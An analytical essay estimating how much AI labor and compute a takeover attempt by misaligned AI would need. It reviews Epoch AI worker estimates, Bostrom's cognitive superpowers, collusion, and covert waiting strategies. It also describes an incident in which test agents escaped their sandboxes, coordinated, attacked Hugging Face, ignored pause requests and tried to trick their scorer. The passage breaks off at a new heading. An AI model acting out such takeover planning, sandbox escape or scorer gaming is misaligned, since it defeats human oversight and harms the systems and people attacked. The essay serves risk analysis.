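# How much AI labor a takeover attempt by misaligned AI would need

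## What running cognitive labor is and how it is counted

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain control over the world's important decisions against human wishes, and humans cannot reverse it. Discussions of takeover usually concern misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Researchers disagree about whether such systems will arise, whether they would attempt a takeover, and whether they would succeed. A narrower question is how much work an attempt would take. It would involve planning, hacking, persuasion, research and a lot of administration. An AI system does this work only while it runs on computer chips, so one can try to estimate the amount of work in workers and in chips.

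Opinions about that size differ enormously. Some writers think a few very capable copies of a model would suffice. Others think that seizing and keeping control would take the labor of millions, and those who stress numbers most speak of hundreds of millions of copies. The labor of a thousand workers would take a small fraction of the hardware a large developer runs, while the labor of tens of millions would occupy most of that developer's chips or require other companies' data centers too. The price of computing limits how fast employers can replace people with AI, but it might not limit a takeover attempt in the same way, since a misaligned AI might run on chips it doesn't pay for.

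There is no agreed list of what a takeover requires, so nobody can use one to estimate how much labor it would take. The *International AI Safety Report* is a synthesis of research prepared with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition is broader than takeover, because it would include a model that nobody could switch off even if that model governed nothing. The report also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, as they would in a takeover, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions.

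For active loss of control, they name seven relevant capabilities: acting autonomously toward long-term goals, deception, inferring what people believe and intend, awareness of the system's own situation, evading oversight, persuasion, and making and maintaining copies of itself. They report that experts do not agree on "exactly what combination or level of capabilities would be required", that the field lacks detailed threat models, and that thresholds are hard to set. The list also gives no quantities. A system might need to persuade people, but the list doesn't specify whether that would take one gifted negotiator working for a month or a hundred thousand correspondents working for years. Any figure for the labor of a takeover has to come from another source, and it will depend on which capabilities are required, which experts dispute.

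### Copies, workers and worker-years

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that define it, and inference is running the trained model. A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model, such as one conversation with a user or one agent working through a programming task. All copies of a model use the same weights, so a developer can run as many at once as its chips have room for.

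The number of copies is the easiest quantity to picture and probably the most misleading. A copy can write much faster than a person thinks and can work through the night, but it can also spend ten times as many tokens on a problem as a competent person would need words. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, warns in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* that one AI instance need not be comparable to one person.

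A human-equivalent worker is the amount of running AI that does the work one person does in a working day, counting only tasks the AI can do. This unit measures a rate of work, so one copy of an AI may count as several workers or a fraction of one, depending on how fast it runs and how many tokens it needs.

A worker-year is a unit of total effort equal to the work one human-equivalent worker does in a year, or 2,000 hours. In theory, 100 workers can supply 100 worker-years in a year, and 25,000 workers can supply the same amount in one eight-hour day. In practice, the two are not interchangeable because many steps in a project have to wait for earlier ones to finish.

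These quantities are easy to confuse. If a million copies each match one worker and run for one week, they do 28,000 worker-years of work, roughly what a firm of 28,000 people does in a year. AI can work every day of the year, so AI that does the daily work of 1,000 people completes 2.92 million hours in a year, or 1,460 worker-years rather than 1,000. This difference is minor beside the other uncertainties, and counting one worker-year per worker per year is close enough for most purposes.

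Worker-years are a better measure of the labor needed to seize control than of the labor needed to hold it. Seizing control is the period in which AI systems overcome human resistance. It ends, so the labor it takes can be totaled in worker-years, however long it lasts. Holding control means doing everything needed afterwards to keep it. Because this has no end date, a more useful measure is the number of workers that must be running at any one time to monitor, repair, administer and respond.

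All of these units, including human-equivalent workers, measure only cognitive labor, meaning work that a person could do at a desk. Physical labor, such as mining, building, guarding or replacing a failed transformer, requires human or robotic bodies, and no quantity of chips supplies it directly. But an AI system can use cognitive labor to obtain physical labor by persuading, paying or threatening people. If Anyone Builds It predicts that an AI could rely on existing human infrastructure and industrial machines until it had built its own.

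### The chips and who pays for them

AI computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same amount. The H100 was the standard chip in AI data centers before newer generations overtook it. The conversion uses manufacturers' specified peak arithmetic speeds. Real performance can differ, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and two sets of chips with the same rating can produce tokens at quite different speeds.

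A misaligned AI could run on such chips through internal deployment or self-exfiltration. In internal deployment, a developer uses its own models inside the company, often before public release, and supplies the hardware. In self-exfiltration, a model would copy its own weights to computers its developer does not control. In either case, the computing power has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the work it would have done had the AI not diverted it. Whoever owns or rents the chips bears that cost. Employers face a different threshold called wage parity, the point at which AI does a task for the same cost as a human worker.

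### Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers

The number of AI workers that a given supply of chips can run is the computing power available for running AI divided by the computing power that one AI worker needs. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about how many artificial general intelligences (systems that can do nearly any human professional's work) might exist at first, gives this formula in its simplest form. The formula is uncontroversial, but nobody knows how much computing power one AI worker needs.

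In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, did a version of this calculation for OpenAI and its model GPT-5. It estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day, then divided that by an estimate of how many tokens correspond to a person's working day.

Epoch AI estimated the daily token output in two ways, one of which starts from the hardware. It used press reports to estimate OpenAI's total stock at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 800,000 to 1.4 million, and assigned about 44% of it, or some 480,000, to inference. Chips in service run well below their peak speed, and Epoch AI assumed that they achieve between 5% and 30% of it. The inference chips would then perform about 10^25 floating-point operations a day (a floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication). Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5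 uses between 50 and 300 billion of its weights for each token, at two operations per weight, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion operations. Dividing the daily operations by the operations per token gives very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The other method starts from usage. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, which Epoch AI extrapolated to 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens a message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Use through OpenAI's API adds perhaps a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

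The agreement between the routes is encouraging, although the hardware range is wide enough to fit many other estimates too. Epoch AI also supported the 19 trillion figure by comparing it with Google, whose models were reportedly processing about 35 trillion tokens a day in July 2025. That comparison now looks weaker, because Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) treats Google's published counts as very likely including both tokens read and tokens written. It supposes for illustration that eight in nine are tokens read, in which case Google's models would have written only about 4 trillion tokens a day in mid-2025.

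The human side of the calculation is harder. People think far more words than they speak or write, so Epoch AI based its first divisor on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a token from GPT-5 accomplishes as much as a token of human thought, which Epoch AI itself doubted.

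Its second divisor comes from observed work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, knows how long skilled humans take on a collection of tasks, mostly in software. On a task that takes a human an hour, such as debugging a particular program, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. An eight-hour working day therefore corresponds to 800,000 to 8 million tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by these figures gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

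Together, the divisors imply that GPT-5 uses between 3 and 33 times as many tokens on an hour of software work as a person has tokens of thought in that hour. The task-based divisor records what the model actually needs, but Epoch AI did not rely on it alone because the ratio varies with the task. In translation, for instance, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. Epoch AI therefore combined both approaches, which gave a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

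The median is near the middle of the task-based range in ratio terms, so the thinking-speed figure seems to have widened the interval more than it shifted the median. The interval is the more important result. Its upper end is 750 times its lower end, and Epoch AI called the whole estimate a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million employees, and the world's working population is a few hundred times larger than 7 million.

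The figure of seven million digital workers for OpenAI in 2025 applies only to tasks the AI can do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have done the jobs of 7 million people. If a model fails at a task however much computing it uses, the number of human-equivalent workers for that task is zero on any number of chips. This restriction matters more for a takeover than for ordinary business, because a company still gains something by automating half of a job, while a takeover attempt that depends on ten steps fails if the model cannot do one of them.

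### Why other counts come out differently

Earlier estimates often skipped tokens and compared chips with brains. A common guess is that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. Running one brain's worth of computation for 24 hours then takes almost 10^20 operations, and OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would support about 100,000 workers. That is some 70 times fewer than Epoch AI's median. (The institute's own text gives the gap as around 500 times, which does not fit its two figures.)

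Most of the disagreement comes from how much computation each method assigns to a token of thought. At 10^15 operations a second and a thinking speed of about eight tokens a second, a human brain uses more than 10^14 operations per token. GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion, which is several hundred times less. The brain method in effect assumes that human-level work takes as much computation as the brain uses for it, whereas the token methods start from the computation the model actually uses per token and estimate how many tokens the work requires. A smaller part of the gap comes from working hours. The brain method counts 24 hours of thinking a day as one worker. If a worker is instead counted as eight hours a day, each simulated brain equals three workers, for a total of about 350,000. The brain figure is also very uncertain, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

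*If Anyone Builds It* guesses in a note that OpenAI was running roughly 200,000 copies of GPT-5 at any one moment in August 2025. This figure counts sessions rather than workers, so it and the 7 million figure could both be right.

One can roughly check whether they are both right. In its 2026 article on computing supply, Epoch AI assumes that users expect a model to write at least 35 tokens a second. A copy that writes at that speed around the clock produces about 3 million tokens a day. Such a copy counts as more than 12 workers by the thinking-speed divisor and between 0.4 and 4 by the task-based divisor. Epoch AI's median of 7 million workers implies about 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, so the same copy counts as about 1.1 workers. For a model like GPT-5 at an ordinary speed, then, the number of copies and the number of workers are nearly equal. This may not last, because a faster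 copy, or a model that needs fewer tokens for the same job, would count as more workers.

The same arithmetic shows that 200,000 copies is hard to reconcile with 19 trillion tokens a day. At 35 tokens a second, they would write 0.6 trillion tokens a day, about one-thirtieth of Epoch AI's figure, and writing 19 trillion would take more than 6 million simultaneous copies. GPT-5 may have run faster than 35 tokens a second, but closing the gap would have required about 1,100 tokens a second in every session. The note does not show how the 200,000 was derived, and it explicitly puts little weight on the comparison between AI instances and a human population. Epoch AI's token count is uncertain, but its steps are visible, so it seems the better basis for a conversion.

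### From chips to workers

Epoch AI's median estimate is 7 million workers running on 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15 per chip. At that rate, a thousand workers need about 70 chips and a million need about 69,000. The 90% interval runs from 400,000 to 300 million workers on the same chips, so a thousand workers could need from about 2 to 1,200 chips.

| Human-equivalent workers | H100-equivalents at the median | If chips do much more work (300 million workers) | If chips do much less work (400,000 workers) |
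|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 70 | about 2 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | about 690 | 16 | 12,000 |
| 100,000 | about 6,900 | 160 | 120,000 |
| 1 million | about 69,000 | 1,600 | 1.2 million |

The range is slightly too wide in one respect, because it holds the number of chips fixed at 480,000 even though part of Epoch AI's interval reflects uncertainty about that number. The effect is small, since the number of chips was uncertain by less than a factor of two and the number of workers by a factor of 750.

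The figures behind the conversion date from 2025, and several have changed since, most clearly the stock of chips, which has grown. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates that OpenAI had the computing capacity of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training. At 15 workers per H100-equivalent, half of that capacity would support about 13 million workers. These totals exclude the chips that Microsoft and other cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's models to their own customers, which Epoch AI thinks might add around 25%. Epoch AI also estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation.

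Adding chips increases the number of workers but not the number of workers per chip. That ratio depends on how many tokens a chip produces and how many a worker needs, and there is newer evidence on both.

Epoch AI modeled how fast the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could serve Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with public weights, and calibrated its estimates against real measurements. The speed depended heavily on the length of the requests. Together, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. Longer requests are slower because a model produces tokens one at a time, and for each one the chip has to fetch from memory a stored record of all the preceding text. When the text is long, these fetches limit the speed, and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle.

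These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, or around 8 million H100-equivalents if the total was 20 million. On that basis, the rate is roughly 2,500 tokens a second per H100-equivalent for short requests, 750 for medium ones and 60 for long ones. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate implies about 460, which is within that range. At 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, the newer figures correspond to about 80 workers per H100-equivalent for short requests, 24 for medium ones and 2 for long ones.

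The low figure matters most here because an agent carrying out a long project keeps a lot of text in context, including its plan, its notes, and the code or correspondence it is handling. If the labor of a takeover resembled that kind of work, a thousand workers would need about 500 chips and a million would need about 500,000, which is seven times the median in the table but still within its range. The comparison is rough because GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 are different models, and because engineers keep reducing the computing power needed to process long texts. Jason Li, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power therefore did nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before, so a conversion from 2025 will understate the labor a chip can supply in later years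 unless models become larger or wordier.

The closest figures from 2026 for how many tokens a worker needs come from companies whose staff use AI heavily. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Most of those were probably tokens that the models read, and after adjusting for this, Epoch AI arrives at about 1 million written tokens per employee per day. Some software engineers at Apple are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million written tokens from a leading commercial model or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. These figures show how much AI people use while also working themselves, or in Apple's case how much they are allowed to use, rather than how much it would take to replace them. Still, the Meta figure and the Apple figure for a leading model fall within the range of 800,000 to 8 million that Epoch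 AI derived from METR's tasks. The 25 million figure is well above that range, and if digital workers came to need that many tokens, each chip would support only about a tenth as many workers.

The conversion also fails at very small scales. It is an average over hundreds of thousands of chips that serve enormous numbers of sessions at once. Much of their efficiency comes from sharing work across sessions, because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory at every step and can use each read for all the sessions it is serving. In Epoch AI's idealized calculation for Kimi K2.6, before allowing for practical losses, a rack of 72 GB200 chips reaches its full output only with about 870 simultaneous users on short requests, or about 130 on medium ones. With only a handful of copies running, most of the rack's capacity is unused.

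Memory sets a firmer limit. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes even when compressed, and each GB200 chip in the rack holds about 186 gigabytes. Holding a single copy therefore takes at least three of these chips, even though the ratio of 15 workers per chip implies that a copy needs less than a tenth of an H100, which is much less powerful.

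## The argument that a few capable copies would be enough

A hundred human-equivalent workers need about seven H100-equivalents at the median conversion rate and 120 at the pessimistic end of the range. Either amount is a tiny part of one data center. Hardware would hardly limit a takeover attempt of this size, so the question is whether an attempt with so little labor could succeed.

The argument that a few capable copies would be enough seems to rest on four claims, though its proponents seldom list them. First, some routes to power have a very large effect for the labor spent, because a discovery made once works everywhere. Second, an AI with ability far above the human level can do things that no number of ordinary workers could. Third, the attempt has to succeed only once, at a time the AI chooses. Fourth, the AI can obtain whatever it lacks at the start after its first success. Someone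 who rejects one of these claims should conclude that a takeover would take more labor, but not necessarily that it is impossible.

### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

The best-known source for this reasoning is philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Its sixth chapter lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarizes them as intelligence amplification (improving its own mind), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, and economic productivity (earning money to spend on the takeover).

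Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world's civilization. An AI with the hacking superpower would be better at hacking than all the security specialists, criminals and intelligence agencies on Earth put together, including their software. It is hard to see how a system with all six superpowers could lose, so most of the dispute is about whether any system would reach that level while everyone else stayed behind.

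In Bostrom's scenario, researchers first build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. It then becomes the main source of its own improvement and perhaps acquires the superpowers it didn't already have. Next it prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to cooperate and, if necessary, escaping human control. It acts openly only in the last phase.

None of this establishes how many copies would be running, because Bostrom's definition concerns what the whole system can do. One of his three forms of superintelligence, collective superintelligence, amounts to massive parallelism, as the computer scientists Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. A system could in principle have the superpowers Bostrom describes because it ran a hundred million copies. The scenario does start small. The economist Robin Hanson,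 a longtime critic, describes it in a passage reproduced by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In his account, one AI system and a small supporting team start with resources that are "tiny on a global scale", and a big innovation in software architecture then lets them pull ahead.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on needing a civilization

Yudkowsky and Soares address the number of copies more directly on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider the objection that taking over the world requires a civilization, and reply that this intuition makes sense for humans. A single person can do little against the world without institutions, suppliers and allies. But an AI might be "dramatically more capable than any human", so they see no strong reason to think the same would be true of it.

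If numbers do turn out to matter, "contrary to our best guess" as they put it in a note, they expect large numbers of AIs to be easy to come by. They argue that with computers, the hard part is getting a machine to do a task at all, and doing it quickly and in bulk comes soon after. Speech recognition, video processing and real-time 3D graphics needed the most expensive machines for only a few years. A new human worker takes decades to raise and train, while anyone with the chips can copy a trained AI at once. They conclude that little time would pass between when a million AI instances could take over and when a million were running.

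They think the number of copies probably doesn't matter, and that an AI would have plenty if it did. They do not give a minimum or claim that ten or a hundred copies would be enough.

What this position implies about labor depends on how capable the AI is assumed to be. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, quotes two of its descriptions of superintelligence: an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and one that is "smarter than humanity collectively". An AI that could beat any person at any task might still lose to several billion people who divide the work among themselves, and it might need a great many copies to match them. An AI smarter than all of humanity together would not have that problem, but assuming such an AI already assumes most of the conclusion that a few copies would be enough.

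### A discovery made once can work everywhere

In most work, output grows with the number of workers. Answering twice as many letters takes twice as many clerks. But a discovery only has to be made once, and using it again takes little labor. Much of the world's computing depends on the same few operating systems and programs, so a flaw in one of them is a flaw in millions of machines. Hacking and technology research, both on Bostrom's list, rely on such discoveries, so the labor they take depends mainly on how hard the discovery is, and much less on how large the world is.

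The trouble with this argument is that a software company that finds a fix can also send it to every customer, and an attacker who uses a flaw widely gives defenders a good chance of noticing it. Defenders will also have AI. Barak and Edelman distinguish "short-term" AI, which produces things people can judge on their own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, from "long-term" AI, which follows its own strategy over years. They argue that the relevant contest is between long-term AI and humans helped by short-term AI. They suggest that such humans might greatly extend the use of formally verified software, which has been mathematically proved to meet its specification. Kraus adds that AI companies and biology laboratories could tighten their security, and that cheap, fast models could continuously review what a more powerful model writes. He notes that there might be billions of other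 highly competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence emerged.

In Kraus's account, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity would not know how to steer these other systems well enough to keep them on its side, and that the systems could collude with each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs with different goals might join forces, and mentions the suggestion that they could build trust by inspecting each other's code. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that a balance of power among many AIs would not protect people if the AIs were willing to coordinate against humans. Kraus answers that aligning AI systems may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and that alignment may not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

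The collusion reply is a better argument that a takeover is possible than that it would need little labor. If an attempt succeeds because a billion defending agents join it, their work counts toward the labor required, however few copies started the attempt. The estimate stays small only if the defenders' AI is much weaker than the attackers' or does nothing to stop them.

### Ability that no number of ordinary workers could match

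Chess is the usual example of how numbers can fail to make up for skill. According to the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the strongest chess program, Stockfish, is rated 3545 and the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, 2839. By the standard rating formula, that 706-point gap means Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games. Adding more players of his strength to his side probably wouldn't close the gap. The outline of an earlier work by Yudkowsky in *New report* cites a similar case among humans, the match in which Garry Kasparov beat "The World", a large team of players who voted on their moves.

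Another version of the argument relies on speed. Bostrom estimates that minds at least a million times faster than human brains are physically possible. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, imagines a small community of AI scientists. Their only advantage over human scientists is that they think a million times faster, so they would make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day.

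This community is small only in its number of copies. A copy that thinks a million times faster than a person and never stops does 24 million hours of human thinking in a day, which equals the work of 3 million people on eight-hour days. At 15 workers per chip, it would need about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and probably more, since running one session at extreme speed uses chips inefficiently. Speed is a good reason not to count copies, but it is not evidence that a takeover would take little labor.

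The remaining kind of ability differs in quality and lets an AI do things that no number of people could do. Such work can't be converted into an equivalent number of human workers.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that more intelligence must bring correspondingly more power. Bostrom had pointed out that a comparatively small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over their surroundings. Davis replied that the much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom had also compared the relation of a superintelligence to a human with that of a human to a mouse. "What if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Davis asked. He also argued that "all that running faster does is to save you time", since a slower machine can do anything a faster one can if its owner is willing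 to wait.

MIRI answered that the advantages Bostrom describes are much larger than any gap between elephants and mice, and that a fast AI would be dangerous precisely because it saves time. MIRI seems right about speed, because a defender who needs a century to find the answer has lost. But MIRI also conceded that if a scientific breakthrough required a new particle accelerator, the time and resources to build it might matter more than the speed of thought. That concession applies to a lot of physics, chemistry and biology, but much less to mathematics or software, where most experiments run on a computer.

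Yudkowsky and Soares, whom Kraus quotes, think a superintelligence would get around slow experiments by relying on advanced simulations and extracting everything it could from existing observations. They also say it would "use its very first experiments to build faster laboratories and faster tools". Kraus accepts that these methods could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that they would make it easy to invent something like microscopic self-replicating factories, "especially for only moderately superhuman AI systems". Where progress depends on experiments, a few copies would spend much of their time waiting for results. Running many experiments in parallel could shorten the wait, but would require more equipment and physical labor.

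Barak and Edelman think that other people also limit how much extra intelligence can help. They argue that in a world with many unpredictable actors, events cannot be forecast beyond some horizon, and extra intelligence adds little past that point. They cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and medical doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much. These figures suggest that society does not pick its leaders mainly for intelligence, but they are weak evidence about superintelligence because they only compare people with other people.

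Barak and Edelman are skeptical that AI would excel at social manipulation, noting that greater intelligence helps little when trying to talk a child out of a toy. They accept that AI may surpass people at hacking and technology research, but they class these as jobs for engineers and scientists, in which AI could excel without becoming a leader. This distinction alone is not very reassuring, because an AI that could break into any computer would not need a leadership position to be dangerous. Their stronger point is that humans would have AI engineers too, so a few copies would need to be much better than the defenders' AI as well as much better than people.

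### Winning once, at a chosen time

Defenders have to protect many things all the time, while an AI planning a takeover can wait for an opportunity, as it does in the covert phase of Bostrom's scenario. Karnofsky also imagines AI systems that behave well for long periods while "mostly waiting for an opportunity to team up and decisively overpower humanity". He compares them to a population that doesn't revolt until it sees a real chance of winning. The population he has in mind is very large, but a small group could wait in the same way and would be easier to overlook. Waiting also lets a small group do more work with the same chips. A hundred workers who prepare for five years do 500 worker-years of work using only a hundred workers' worth of chips at any time.

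However long it prepares, the AI cannot rehearse the whole plan. Barak and Edelman say that a long-term strategy "cannot be assessed with confidence until it is implemented". *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes a related point about forecasting from the researcher Neil Lawrence, that uncertainty accumulates quickly as one looks ahead, until things become "too misty to compute". Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world by overcoming a long series of obstacles. Kraus objects that success at each one is "far from guaranteed". Even small chances of failure compound over many steps. A plan of ten independent steps that each succeed nine times in ten works only 35% of the time, and for the whole plan to reach 90%, each step has to succeed about 99 times in 100.

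An AI could raise its chances by preparing several ways to carry out each step. If each way works 70% of the time and the failures are independent, at least one of four will work more than 99% of the time. Preparing four ways would take about four times the labor, but the workforce would still be small. The argument is weakest in assuming that failures are independent, because although a failure caused by bad luck leaves the other ways open, somebody who notices an attempt may block them all.

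Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that humans will probably fail to align a superintelligence. They compare the task to building a space probe, whose defects often appear only after launch. A takeover plan has the same difficulty, because the AI has never carried one out in the real world. They could answer that a superintelligence would be a far better engineer than the people who build space probes, and that it could test many parts of its plan in private. That may well be true, but the claim about winning once would then depend on the claim about very high ability.

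Defenders would also keep improving while an AI waited, and its developer might replace it with a newer model. Kraus criticizes the Sable story for treating the rest of the world as static. In the story, the developer does no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies that detect Sable's cyberattacks blame human hackers. Even if defenders stopped one AI, others might try. If twenty systems each had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 64%, provided that defenders learned nothing from the failures.

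### Getting the rest after the first success

A small group of copies does not need every skill and resource at the start if it can use one to get the others. Bostrom suggests that an AI with strong research skills might build itself social skills. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* reading group discussion extended this to other superpowers, suggesting that an AI superb at social manipulation could persuade human researchers to improve it, and one good at hacking or business could get the money to pay them. The same idea applies to physical resources. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that an AI would start with human infrastructure, and they note that humans built an industrial civilization from nothing.

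Bostrom has a more formal version of this idea, the "wise singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities passes the threshold if a patient, internally coordinated agent with no opponents could use it to take over much of the reachable universe. He thinks the threshold is low enough that human intelligence passes it, as do some much narrower sets of skills. This is a reason to think that an AI that had already won could acquire almost anything else, but we can't infer much from it about how the AI would win, because the definition assumes that the agent has no opponents.

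An AI's early success may not last if people oppose it. Another participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion imagined an AI so good at trading that it acquired a large share of the world's wealth. Someone replied that the world would close its stock markets for good before it let a single trader become so dominant. Money and contracts are useful only while other people honor them, and an AI could rely on a stolen computer only until the owner noticed. Davis argued that engineers could easily give any machine an "off" switch that the machine could not block. Karnofsky accepts that if people recognized an attempt in time, they could attack or shut down the places where most of the servers were. He thinks that AIs would find a way to become safe from shutdown, but he is discussing a large population of AIs. A hundred copies on a few dozen chips would be easier to hide but, once discovered,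 much easier to switch off.

An early lead may also grow slowly. Barak and Edelman argue that if AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power, then intelligence amplification depends more on acquiring resources than on clever research. In that case, an AI with seven chips could not become much more capable until it had many more of them. Hanson questions whether one small system would outgrow everyone else. He writes in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that many people seem to find it obvious that the whole world is at risk if one group loses control of one AI, but he says "It's not (obvious)".

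Even if the first success lasts, the takeover still requires later work. Copies on newly acquired chips would do some of it, and people whom the AI had persuaded or paid would do more. A few copies could therefore be enough to start a takeover that needs a very large amount of labor in total.

### What a workforce of tens or hundreds would require

Suppose a hundred human-equivalent AI workers had one year. In that time they would have to make at least one discovery that could decide the outcome and that the world's specialists, with AI of their own, had missed or failed to guard against. The discovery could not depend on slow experiments or much equipment, and the plan built on it would have to work without a full rehearsal. The plan would also have to give the AI control of other people's labor or computers before anyone could reverse that, because a hundred workers could not do the rest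 themselves.

These conditions are demanding, but they are not independent. An extraordinarily capable AI would be more likely to meet all of them, while one only somewhat better than human experts might meet none. Whether a few copies seem likely to be enough therefore depends mostly on how capable one expects the AI to be, relative to the defenders and their AI, when it makes its attempt.

The argument also depends on what other copies of the same model are doing. Developers normally run as many copies as their customers will pay for, so a model capable enough to take over with a hundred copies would probably soon be running in far larger numbers. A hundred copies might be on their own early in internal deployment, or after a self-exfiltration to a small set of computers. Otherwise, there could be millions of others with the same weights. If those copies share the hundred's goals, the workforce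 is no longer small. If they work faithfully for their users instead, the hundred face a much larger number of equally capable opponents.

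## How much labor hacking, persuasion and weapons work have taken

Most accounts of how an AI might take power include hacking, persuasion and weapons-making. People or AI systems have already done all three on some scale, so we can look at how many workers or hours they used and what they achieved. These cases give some idea of which parts of a takeover attempt would take little labor and which would take a lot, though none of them was an attempt to take over the world.

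### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own task and its own isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI had not permitted the agents to reach the internet or communicate with each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to do both. Over several days, without direction from any human, they broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

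OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI, investigated how the agents behaved between July 7 and 13.

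If each copy does the work of about 1.1 people, as Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 imply, 1,200 agents running for all seven days would do roughly 74,000 hours of human-equivalent work, or 37 worker-years. The 700 that attacked Hugging Face would do about 12 worker-years between July 10 and 13, as much as a team of 50 does in three months. Those 700 agents would need around 50 H100-equivalents at the median rate, or nearly 400 at the rate for agents that handle long texts. Many agents probably did not run for the whole period, so the real totals may be lower. But OpenAI reports that the agents most responsible used a very large amount of reasoning, and a newer model may differ a lot from GPT-5.

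Much of this labor was unnecessary. Greenblatt writes that the agents developed a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the automated scorer, because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. One group of agents also kept Hugging Face's machines so busy that another group's work was stuck in a queue, and the first group ignored requests to pause. Newsbeast's *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο*, a Greek news report on a Hugging Face briefing for security professionals, describes agents that repeated finished work, lost track of what they were doing and hid their traces badly. A better organized group might have broken in with much less than 12 worker-years.

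Single agents made some of the most important discoveries. One found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally left in public, and shared them with the other agents. This fits the argument that a few capable copies would be enough, since every agent could use a discovery once one had made it. But it's hard to know in advance which agent will make the discovery, and tens of thousands of OpenAI's agents were trying. OpenAI thinks that pooling their work let the agents do far more than any one of them could have done alone. Axios describes an agent that handed its work to a successor when its computing budget was running out, so the project could outlast the agents working on it. It's unknown how many agents the break-in needed.

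### A simulated attack and a real espionage campaign

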